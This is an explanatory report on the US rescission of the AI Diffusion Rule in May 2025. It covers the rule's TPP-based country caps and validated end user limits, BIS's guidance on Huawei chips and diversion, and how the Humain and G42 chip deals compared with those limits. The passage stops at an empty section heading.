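# The Rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf Chip Deals of May 2025

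## The AI Diffusion Rule and the limits it set for Saudi Arabia and the UAE

On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The department told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement later, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). President Donald Trump was in Riyadh that day for the Saudi-US Investment Forum, where companies announced large AI chip deals.

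### How the United States licensed chips for the Gulf before 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. If an item is on its control list, the seller may need an export license, which permits a particular shipment to a particular recipient. BIS publishes in advance how it will review license applications. A "presumption of approval" means that officials will normally grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse, and a "presumption of denial" means the reverse. BIS also writes license exceptions, which let sellers ship without applying if buyer and seller meet the conditions. The controls cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

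The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips to control. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The tightest controls begin at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that pack their computing power densely enough. BIS was still using the measure in January 2026, when it issued a rule that lets officials consider exports to China of chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. TPP also suits a quota because the figures for individual chips can be added together, so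 a thousand H100s total 15.8 million TPP.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE already needed licenses for AI chips before 2025. The first American controls on these chips, in October 2022, dealt with China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, the bureau's lists of countries that raise security concerns. Countries also in the more trusted groups A:5 or A:6 were exempt from this extension. The UAE is in D:4 and in neither trusted group, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub, a site for export lawyers, lists both Gulf states among the destinations covered. The extension was meant to stop firms from countries of concern from buying chips through subsidiaries and branches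 abroad, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Expands Export Controls on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*.

In practice, getting a license could require long negotiations. The best-known case is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes months of talks, by the end of which G42 had divested from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. The US government considered the result a success, but most of those involved found the process frustrating, and US officials doubted they could repeat it for every country and deal.

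### What the rule was for, and whom it covered

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended the license requirement for top AI chips to the whole world but offered easier terms to the countries and companies that BIS considered safer. BIS reasoned that nobody can train a leading AI model without a large cluster of advanced chips, so limits on the chips would also limit the spread of the models. It wanted the large clusters to be in places where there was a low risk that the chips would be diverted to a country such as China or used on its behalf. It pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was required.

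BIS also wanted foreign hospitals, universities and businesses to have enough computing power for ordinary purposes, and American companies to be able to build data centers abroad. In a fact sheet on the rule, the White House described the goal as a world whose AI "runs on American rails". According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials also hoped to replace one-off deals like the one with G42 with a standard process in which large cloud companies would act as gatekeepers. The rule also required a license to export the weights, or trained numerical parameters, of the most powerful AI models whose developers keep the weights private. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule.

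The rule divided the world into what people usually call tiers:

- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 close partners, among them the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea. Companies based there could generally buy chips for use there without a license, after certifying that they would follow certain conditions.
- Tier 2 was most of the world, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Buyers there faced the numerical limits.
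- Tier 3 was the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5, such as China, Russia and Iran, together with Macau. BIS left its strict treatment of them as it was.

In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) calls Tier 2 a catch-all because it grouped India, Israel and Switzerland with Yemen. He describes the two Gulf states in this tier as major AI investors that remain outside Western intelligence-sharing arrangements. The rule considered where a company was headquartered as well as where it operated, so a Saudi company with a data center in Germany could not use the exception available to German companies there.

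The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and BIS published it two days later in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency gathers public comments. BIS delayed the duty to comply until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, and until 15 January 2026 for a few of the security requirements for data centers. Many accounts mistake the May compliance date for the effective date, and so wrongly say that Commerce rescinded the rule two days before it took effect.

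The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained that companies could use the new exceptions and authorizations immediately, and that BIS would count exports against each country's limit from 1 January. On the day of the Riyadh forum, the rule had been in force for four months, and companies were due to start complying two days later. The announcement left the rule's text in the regulations because BIS had not yet published the formal notice of rescission it promised.

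### The country cap, step by step

If BIS had enforced the rule, a company selling 10,000 H100s to a Saudi buyer with no special status in the second half of 2025 would have applied for a license. It would have attached the purchase order and stated the order's total TPP, 158 million (10,000 × 15,800). Officials would then have checked how much TPP BIS had licensed to Saudi Arabia since the start of 2025, and presumed in favor of approval if the new order kept the total within 790 million. The license would normally have lasted a year, and Saudi Arabia's running total would have risen by 158 million.

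Five orders of that size would have used up the cap. BIS would have reviewed a sixth under a "policy of denial", which the law firm Perkins Coie took to mean a refusal (*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025).

Harithas converts the 790 million into 49,901 H100s and puts their price at roughly $1.25 billion. For comparison, he says, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older, weaker chips. The cap was a single allowance for 2025 through 2027, so a country that used it up in the first year would have had to wait until 2028 for more. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke down, or that their owner sold or moved elsewhere, dropped out of the total. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that less advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count either.

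BIS gave every Tier 2 country the same cap. A government could get up to twice as much, 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House described these agreements as aligning a country with American policy on export controls, clean energy and technology security. The list of countries that had given such assurances was empty when BIS published the rule. Rhodium Group points out that the rule had no procedure for moving a Tier 2 country to Tier 1, so a doubled cap was the most a government could get for its country as a whole.

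The rule was clearly worse for the Gulf than the 2023 controls in one respect, because those controls had no numerical ceiling. But buyers in Saudi Arabia and the UAE had already been applying for licenses for more than a year, whereas buyers in India or Switzerland had needed none, and a presumption of approval up to a published figure was more predictable than open-ended talks. Harithas counts the UAE among the countries that might gain for this reason. He slightly overstates the change when he describes purchases within the country cap as free of licensing, since they still needed a license, which BIS expected to grant.

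### What did not count against the cap

Small orders were the simplest way around the cap. A buyer outside Tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and the chips did not count toward its country's cap. BIS attached conditions to keep large buyers from splitting up their orders. The limit applied to the parent company and everything it owned, the chips had to come directly from the exporter rather than a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that it was within the limit. BIS did not limit how many buyers in a country could order this way. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify.

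Gulf buyers may not have been able to use this exception. The section that created it excludes only Tier 3, but another paragraph of the rule, as BIS published it in January, omits the small-order exception from those available for advanced chips going to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Read literally, that paragraph excludes the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The omission looks like a drafting error, since BIS described the exception as open to everyone outside Tier 3, and Harithas assumes that buyers in the Middle East could use it.

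Large projects needed another route, the validated end user program, under which BIS vets and approves data-center companies to receive chips without separate licenses. BIS had opened the program to data centers in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule split it in two.

A company from Tier 2, such as G42, could apply to become a *national* validated end user, with each approval covering one country. Each approved company had its own allowance in each country, which began at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, passed 1.58 billion at the end of that year and reached 5.064 billion in the first quarter of 2027. The White House gave the final figure as 320,000 advanced GPUs (the processors used for AI) over two years. BIS based the schedule on its forecast of the clusters that the most advanced models would require, but set the allowances about twelve months behind that forecast. An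 approved company in Abu Dhabi could therefore have built very large data centers while staying roughly one generation behind the frontier.

An applicant had to meet American federal standards for physical and computer security, vet its staff, avoid ties to the armed forces and intelligence services of Tier 3 countries, and end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from China. It also had to report its stock of chips twice a year. BIS was inconsistent about what the applicant's government had to do. It wrote in one passage that the United States "may" seek assurances from that government before approving a company, but the program's guidelines made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. Harithas thought the UAE was well placed in this respect because it had already signed a memorandum on AI with the United States.

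Companies based in Tier 1, in practice mainly cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, could apply to become *universal* validated end users. One approval covered data centers anywhere outside Tier 3. BIS limited these companies by shares of their own computing power rather than by a fixed allowance in TPP. Each could place no more than 7% of its total in any one Tier 2 country and no more than 25% in all Tier 2 countries together. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Saudi Arabia and another 70,000 in the UAE, and more as it grew.

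### Why a fixed cap buys fewer chips each year

BIS set the limits in TPP rather than in numbers of chips, and each new generation of chips has a higher TPP. Harithas used data from the research firm SemiAnalysis to recalculate the familiar chip counts for two newer Nvidia products, the B200 and the GB300.

| Limit | TPP | H100 | B200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,901 | 21,987 | 13,192 |
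| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 | 742 | 448 |
| National validated end user, from early 2027 | 5.064 billion | 319,874 | 140,666 | 84,400 |

Dividing the cap by 15,800 TPP per chip gives about 50,000 chips. Each GB300 has close to 60,000 TPP, so GB300s use up the same cap almost four times as fast. Harithas concludes that "nominally generous caps become more restrictive" over time.

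The fixed country cap would have become more restrictive over time, and the falling number of chips it allowed is only part of the reason. Thirteen thousand GB300s have the same TPP as 50,000 H100s, so a country that bought the newer chips would have lost no computing power. But it would have fallen behind as others built larger clusters. BIS expected demand to rise quickly, and its allowance for national validated end users grew eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, in step with the clusters it thought the leading developers would need. By that forecast, a country cap that was respectable in January 2025 would have been small two years later. The limits on universal validated end users avoided this problem because they were percentages of a company's total computing power, so they rose as the total grew.

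This mattered more to the Gulf in the long term than in the short term. Harithas found that confirmed data-center capacity there was fairly modest through 2027, with 406 megawatts planned by G42 and its affiliate Khazna, but found projects of several gigawatts after that.

### A cap on the country and a cap on the buyer

The rule's limit of 50,000 advanced chips for the UAE applied only to chips that BIS would license to buyers without special status, though people often describe it as a limit on the whole country. Validated end users' chips came under a separate limit for each company, and BIS did not count them toward the country's total.

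BIS explained the difference with a hypothetical "company ABC". While ABC is an ordinary buyer, every chip it receives under a license counts against its host country's allowance of 790 million TPP. Once ABC becomes a national validated end user, it no longer needs those licenses, and its chips count against its own allowance instead of the country's. Similarly, if an American cloud company had universal status, its chips in Abu Dhabi would have counted toward a limit of 7% of its own computing power. Without that status, any chips it imported under an ordinary license would have counted against the UAE's allowance.

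From the second quarter of 2025, a single national validated end user could hold more computing power than the country cap allowed all ordinary buyers together, and by 2027 more than six times as much. BIS allowed several such companies in one country, each with a full allowance, so the rule set no fixed limit on the number of chips in Saudi Arabia or the UAE. The number would have depended mainly on which companies BIS approved. If either government withdrew from the arrangement between them, BIS could revoke the status of the national validated end users in that country and, where appropriate, stop universal ones from operating there.

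## What Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, and the reasons it gave

Commerce announced the rescission in a short press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the bureau, had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The bureau planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and to issue a replacement rule "in the future", but gave no date for either. Kessler gave the only hint of what the replacement might look like, promising "a bold, inclusive strategy to American AI technology with trusted foreign countries" without naming the countries.

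Five days before the announcement, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) had already reported that the administration intended to repeal the rule and replace it with something simpler.

### Announcement, non-enforcement and formal repeal

Accounts from that week differ on whether Commerce had already rescinded the rule. Nextgov reported in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) that Commerce "has rescinded" it, and the research firm Kharon wrote that BIS had scrapped it. Some law firms were more careful. Reed Smith wrote that Commerce intended to rescind the rule, and WilmerHale, in *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), treated it as suspended.

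The careful lawyers were right, because a press release cannot change a federal regulation. To remove the rule's text, BIS had to publish a new rule in the Federal Register. It did not do so until 19 November 2026, and even then it removed only most of the text. Until that date, the country caps, the exceptions and the validated end user program stayed in the regulations. The immediate change was in enforcement, since a company that broke the AI Diffusion Rule after 13 May could expect BIS to take no action. This was weaker protection than a repeal, because an under secretary who tells officials not to enforce a rule can also withdraw that instruction.

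The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that, for compliance purposes, the instruction appeared to return the controls to their state before January 2025. Sellers could disregard the worldwide license requirement, and the new control on model weights was effectively gone. The older license requirements still applied to the Gulf states and other listed countries, and to chips going anywhere to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

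On 14 May, a company with a Saudi customer still had to apply for a license. The country cap also remained in the regulations, but nobody enforced it. This mismatch between the regulations and BIS's practice left legal questions open for more than a year. Commerce was still issuing guidance on sales to Chinese companies abroad when Bloomberg Law published *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026).

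### The rewording of the release

BIS published two versions of the release. The first was dated 12 May, according to MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025), though reporters covered it as news on the 13th. In it, BIS wrote that Commerce had "initiated" a rescission and that using Ascend AI chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. In the second version, dated 13 May, BIS wrote that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and it only warned companies about "the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips.

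The change of verb had no legal effect, since BIS had to publish a rule either way. The change on Huawei was more substantial, because BIS went from declaring a violation to warning of a possible one.

BIS changed the wording between 13 and 16 May. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) quoted the original at 3:17 p.m. Washington time on the 13th, and on the 16th the law firm Akin Gump added a note to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) about an updated release. The date on the later version does not narrow this down, since an agency can keep the original date when it corrects an announcement. Kharon refers to a BIS news release on Wednesday the 14th, which may have been the revised one.

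Chinese protests may explain the change. China and the United States had just agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs on each other, and China's commerce ministry objected that the Huawei warning broke the understanding reached there. CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025) reported that on 19 May the ministry acknowledged the new wording but said the substance was the same. BIS had changed its summary of the guidance, but users of Huawei's chips did still risk penalties under the guidance itself.

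### The three guidance documents

BIS issued three guidance documents with the release, covering Chinese chips, AI training for Chinese companies, and smuggling. WilmerHale explains that the documents could create license duties even though they are not regulations. Some of those duties depend on what a seller knows, and a company that has received an official warning would struggle to claim that it did not know. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) points out that the legal definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred or will occur.

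That definition matters most for Huawei's chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10* (2025) concerns a long-standing ban on buying, selling, using, storing or servicing a controlled item if one knows that it is connected with an export violation. BIS's argument has several steps:

1. Chinese companies probably design their advanced AI chips with American software, or have them made on equipment that derives from American technology, so US export controls cover the chips.
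2. The designer would therefore have needed a license to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed another to send back the finished chips.
3. Unless BIS granted those licenses, the production of the chips probably involved a violation.
4. Anyone who now uses the chips, in any country, risks breaking the law as well.

BIS applied this presumption to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D by name. It listed prison, fines and loss of export privileges as possible penalties, and made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test its capabilities. Users could protect themselves by checking with the supplier that the necessary licenses existed. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a company can overcome the presumption in principle but would find it hard in practice.

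The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) addresses Chinese companies' ability to rent chips in foreign data centers instead of importing them. BIS warned that a seller may need a license if it knows that a data-center company will use the chips to train AI models for a company based in China, and that an American who supports the training may need one too. But the requirement applies only if the seller or supporter also knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, so it does not cover ordinary commercial training. BIS overstated the document's reach in its press release, which mentioned inference (running a finished model) as well as training. The policy statement covers only training.

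BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven warning signs and seven precautions for sellers. The warning signs include a customer who bought no advanced chips before the first controls in October 2022, a home address given for a large order, and a data center that lacks the power and cooling to run the chips. BIS also recommended extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more. That would include much of what Gulf companies were planning, such as the 100-megawatt campus that Harithas lists among G42's projects.

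### Did the rule burden companies and stifle innovation?

In the release, BIS said it was dropping the rule because the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with regulation. It gave no figures for either claim, and because companies did not have to comply until 15 May, there was no record of actual harm to cite.

The industry had been making the same complaint since January. Nvidia's vice president Ned Finkle called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" and "sweeping overreach" in a blog post that Fortune (2025) quotes. The trade associations for chip companies and chip-equipment makers had written to President Biden to object, according to Virtualization Review (2025). The Biden White House's answer was that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to need no license.

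The White House and the companies could both be right, the first about orders and the second about the burden. A single order for 170,000 chips contains as many chips as a hundred orders of 1,700, so the few buyers above the limit could still account for most of the chips. Harithas counts 19 separate certification and policy requirements for the companies that wanted universal approval, covering everything from the security of chips in transit to their disposal. Four federal departments would review each application. He adds that data-center companies borrow heavily to build, so even a short wait for approval could leave them with loan payments due on empty buildings. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7% limit for a single country.

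The claim about innovation is harder to support. The rule did not limit how many chips companies could buy for use in the United States, so it could have slowed American innovation only indirectly, for example by reducing Nvidia's sales or the cloud companies' growth abroad. Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that the policy would protect security without stifling innovation. The AI company Anthropic argued in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that there were too few chips and too little power equipment to build on a large scale both at home and abroad, and that limits on foreign purchases would keep construction in the United States. Anthropic had a financial interest in the rule because it needed scarce chips for its own models, as did Nvidia, which wanted to sell to as many customers as possible.

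### Did the rule demote the Gulf states?

BIS also said the rule would have harmed diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". MeriTalk counts about 120 countries that faced caps. For many of them the complaint was fair. Buyers in Poland, Switzerland and Israel had needed no license before the rule, and Harithas expected Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO allies, to resent their treatment bitterly. He rejects the defense that most of these countries were never going to compete at the frontier of AI anyway, arguing that forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to win.

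Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the UAE had needed licenses since 2023, so "downgrading" does not describe what the AI Diffusion Rule did to those countries. The rule narrowed the existing gap between them and countries such as Switzerland and Israel by putting them all in the same tier. Once BIS stopped enforcing it, a Swiss company could again buy advanced chips without a license, but a Saudi company still needed one. BIS confirmed this in its diversion guidance the same day, which listed a purchaser's address in a country subject to the license requirement for advanced chips as a warning sign. Taken literally, this meant that American sellers should be wary of any buyer in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi. American executives were in Riyadh that day for the investment forum.

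The Gulf governments still had reasons to dislike the rule, including its numerical ceiling and its aim of keeping them behind the frontier. Harithas predicted that the Gulf states and India would privately resent depending on Washington's goodwill. BIS may therefore have been right about the diplomatic damage in the Gulf, even though the two countries had lost no status. BIS mentioned neither country in the release and did not connect the rescission with the deals that companies were announcing in Riyadh.

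### Would buyers have turned to China?

Critics of the rule also often argued that countries unable to buy enough American chips would buy Chinese ones, and the United States would lose sales and influence. BIS left this argument out of the release. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters on 30 April that China was "right behind us" and that new rules should speed up the spread of American technology, according to NTD's *US Issues Huawei Chips Warning, Signaling New AI Diffusion Rule*. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* reports that Nvidia feared Chinese suppliers would fill the gap.

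A week after the release, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, used this argument to defend the repeal. As evidence that the rule had been a mistake, he shared reports of a speech in which a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a national AI project would run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The speech was poor evidence, because the deputy minister's office retracted the remarks and Huawei said that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*).

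Harithas makes a more careful version of the case. He thought Tier 2 countries would drift away slowly rather than defect to China. They would invest in their own simpler chips and build on freely available AI models, many of them Chinese. He did not think China could replace Nvidia in the short term. Huawei's Ascend 910B performs 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, he notes, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip of the time. He also cites a forecast that China would make 1.8 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, when American companies would have installed 14.3 million chips in the United States alone, all of them more powerful.

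Other estimates of China's output are just as low. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Huawei would reportedly make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, with a combined computing capacity of less than 1% of what its American competitors produce. Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND expected Chinese AI models to match American ones within the year, but in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* he stresses that the United States owns far more chips, and better ones. Heim is comparing the chips each country has, not how many China could export, but a shortage at home leaves China few to sell abroad.

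Even so, the totals do not rule out sales to the Gulf. The Ascend 910C performs 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, by Anthropic's figures, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500. China would have needed about 63,000 of them to match one country cap of 790 million TPP, or 3.5% of the output forecast Harithas cites. China could have supplied that many to a favored customer by making Chinese companies wait, though Harithas thinks it would have served them first. The buyer would also have had to accept much weaker software and, after 13 May, the risk of American penalties for using the chips.

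The rule's designers had also considered Chinese competition. Rhodium Group infers that they aimed partly to tie other countries to American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. Both sides therefore expected China to become a serious supplier eventually. The critics feared that caps would speed this up by creating a market for Chinese chips, while the designers thought buyers would have to accept American terms for a few years.

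### What supporters of the rule wanted to change

Anthropic was the rule's most prominent corporate supporter. In its comment of 29 April 2025, it urged the administration to keep the rule in force while making any changes, and to keep the compliance date of 15 May. It wrote that Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips before that date and that a delay would give them more time. The comment described smugglers hiding processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packing them with live lobsters, and cited a Singapore case in which prosecutors alleged fraud involving $390 million worth of servers. Anthropic argued that a worldwide license requirement would stop Chinese companies from buying chips through shell companies in countries with no controls.

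Anthropic also asked for changes, some of them stricter. It wanted BIS to lower the limit under which small orders could go unreviewed, because it saw a smuggling risk in such orders worth about $40 million. It asked for more funding for BIS to enforce the controls. Anthropic also proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling be required to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would have to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

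Anthropic wanted the rule to be more generous in one respect, by letting countries with strong data-center security and export controls move up a tier. Harithas, who was much more critical of the rule, proposed a similar "Tier 2A", with larger caps and faster approvals for countries that had invested heavily in data centers and agreed to step up enforcement. He also suggested reviewing the caps every year so that they kept pace with the technology. Either proposal would have partly addressed the complaint about second-tier status without dropping the rule.

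Harithas thought the Trump administration would more likely than not keep and expand the rule, because the caps gave Washington something to bargain with. The Carnegie Endowment also listed leverage in deals with individual countries as one of the rule's three priorities. When the administration decided not to enforce the rule, it lost that leverage over countries such as India and Switzerland, whose companies could again buy chips freely. It kept much of its leverage over Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which still needed American licenses for every large purchase.

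## The Riyadh forum and the Gulf chip deals

The UAE was asking the Trump administration for easier access to Nvidia chips at least two months before the Riyadh forum. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, its national security adviser and the president's brother, made the case in Washington in March 2025. During his visit the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure, according to Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, a Bloomberg report. The main events of May 2025 followed quickly:

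- 7 May: Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) reported that the administration would drop the rule the next day and issue new guidance within a few months. The next day passed without an announcement. In a Bloomberg report that called the repeal "not yet final", Lai and Hawkins wrote that the new approach would probably rest on direct negotiations with countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia.
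- Before Trump's trip: White House adviser David Sacks spent several days in the UAE and met Sheikh Tahnoon.
- 13 May: Trump began his Gulf tour in Riyadh. Nvidia and its competitor AMD announced deals with Humain, a new Saudi state-owned AI company, and Commerce announced the rescission. Bloomberg reported the same day that Washington was negotiating a much larger deal with the UAE.
- 15 May: Trump met the UAE's president in Abu Dhabi, on the rule's compliance date. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement on chips.

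During the Abu Dhabi visit, the two governments also announced an AI partnership and a 5-gigawatt data-center campus, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. G42 and five other technology companies soon announced Stargate UAE, the first project under the partnership.

### Contracts, announcements and press reports

The Humain deal was the most specific of these, but most of its chips belonged to a long-term plan. Nvidia announced that Humain would build data centers of up to 500 megawatts with "several hundred thousand" GPUs over five years, starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300s. TechRadar describes a signed strategic agreement, but Futuriom's *NVIDIA & AMD Score AI Hub Deals in Saudi Arabia* (2025) says only that Humain "intends to buy" the several hundred thousand GPUs.

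AMD agreed to supply chips and software for data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Notebookcheck describes the AMD and Nvidia orders together as part of a $10 billion program announced by Humain's chairman, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. It also says the first 18,000 Nvidia chips would be enough for a 500-megawatt facility, which cannot be right. Humain later planned 84 megawatts for about 27,000 GPUs, and at that rate 18,000 would need only 56 megawatts.

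In the UAE, the governments signed a framework for cooperation on AI, but the chip numbers came from anonymous sources, who told Bloomberg and Reuters that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through 2027. G42 would get a fifth. The rest would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, according to Freifeld's Reuters report, *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, and the arrangement might run until 2030. Bloomberg's sources warned that the terms could still change, and Malay Mail (2025), which carried the Reuters report, called the agreement a draft. The research firm SemiAnalysis nevertheless described the 500,000 as a guaranteed quota.

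### The deals measured against the caps

A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000 because it performs roughly 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers (15,000 × 4). By TPP, it equals 3.8 H100s. As a rough check, this falls within the range implied by Bloomberg's sources, who equated G42's share of 300,000 chips over three years with 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, or between 3.3 and 5 H100s per chip.

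Humain's first 18,000 GB300s therefore come to 1.08 billion TPP. As an ordinary buyer, Humain could have received about 13,000 of them before using up Saudi Arabia's entire basic cap of 790 million TPP through 2027. The whole order would have fitted within the doubled cap of 1.58 billion if the Saudi government had given the required assurances and nobody else had bought much.

Humain would have done better as a national validated end user. The quarterly schedule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the rule, raises an approved company's allowance to 1.266 billion TPP in July 2025. From then on, Humain could have installed the whole order without using any of the country cap, provided BIS had approved the company and the two governments had made an arrangement. Humain was too new to have a security record, but the rule also accepted a credible plan for meeting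 the standards.

The result changes if "GB300" means Nvidia's GB300 "superchip", which joins two GPUs to a CPU, rather than a single GPU. Notebookcheck interprets the 18,000 as GPUs, while TechRadar interprets them as superchips. If TechRadar is right, the order doubles to 2.16 billion TPP, which exceeds either country cap. Even with approval, Humain would have had to wait until April 2026 to install all of it.

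| Purchase | TPP | Basic country cap (790 million) | Doubled country cap (1.58 billion) | National validated end user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's first 18,000, as single GPUs | 1.08 billion | Above | Below | Fits from July 2025 |
| Humain's first 18,000, as two-GPU units | 2.16 billion | Above | Above | Fits from April 2026 |
| G42's reported 300,000 through 2027 | 18 billion | Above | Above | Above the final limit of 5.064 billion |

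G42's share would have exceeded every limit in the rule. The 100,000 chips planned for the first year come to 6 billion TPP, more than the rule would have allowed an approved company even in 2027. Bloomberg's sources put G42's total at about four times what the rule would have let it buy, which is roughly correct if BIS had approved G42 as a validated end user. G42's share was nearly 23 times the basic country cap.

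The American companies' share was bigger still, at 400,000 chips or 24 billion TPP a year, but their limit depended on their size. To keep the first year's chips within the 7% limit for universal validated end users, the participating companies would together have needed the equivalent of about 22 million H100s worldwide. Harithas cites a forecast of 14.3 million chips of various kinds for American companies at home by the end of 2025. This rough comparison suggests that the first year's imports would have strained the limit even if every large American company had taken part, and the reports named only a few. By the end of 2027, the companies would have needed the equivalent of about 65 million H100s. Their growth would have raised the limit, but probably not by enough.

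### Whether the rescission made the deals possible

Neither Humain nor G42 received approval for its chips until November, but many readers in mid-May could have concluded that Trump had lifted the rule and released the chips. Fortune (2025) covered the Humain order and the rescission in one article on 14 May, and wrote that the administration had given both companies increased access.

The best evidence for a connection is the size of the UAE plan. The rule could not be read to allow 300,000 GB300s at G42, so the administration had to change the limits or abandon them. Officials also seem to have planned the two policies together. A week before the forum, Bloomberg's sources described individual deals with the Gulf states as the likely substitute for the rule, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rewrite AI Chip Curbs Reviled by Nvidia and US Allies* (2025) mentioned the same possibility on the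 day of the announcement.

After meeting Sheikh Tahnoon, Sacks wrote that China was catching up fast and that the country building its "partner ecosystem the fastest" would win. This strategic argument conflicts directly with the rule's aim of keeping companies like G42 behind the frontier, but it is not evidence that any particular deal depended on the rescission.

The timing of the rescission is weaker evidence of a link to the Riyadh trip than it seems. With the compliance deadline approaching, the administration had to act that week or start enforcing a rule it disliked. Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025) linked the decision to that deadline and to opposition from major technology companies and foreign governments, pressures that would have existed without the trip.

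The validated end user program could have accommodated Humain's first order within months, without the rescission. The framework that the United States and the UAE signed looks like the sort of arrangement that program required. The rescission did not by itself allow any chip sales to the Gulf, because sellers still needed licenses to export there. BIS could also have raised the limits for the UAE alone and kept the rule for everyone else.

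The rescission removed the ceiling on future licenses for the Gulf. That mattered a great deal for the UAE plan but much less for the 18,000 chips announced in Riyadh. The number of chips Gulf companies would get now depended on what BIS was willing to license.

### The licenses of autumn 2025

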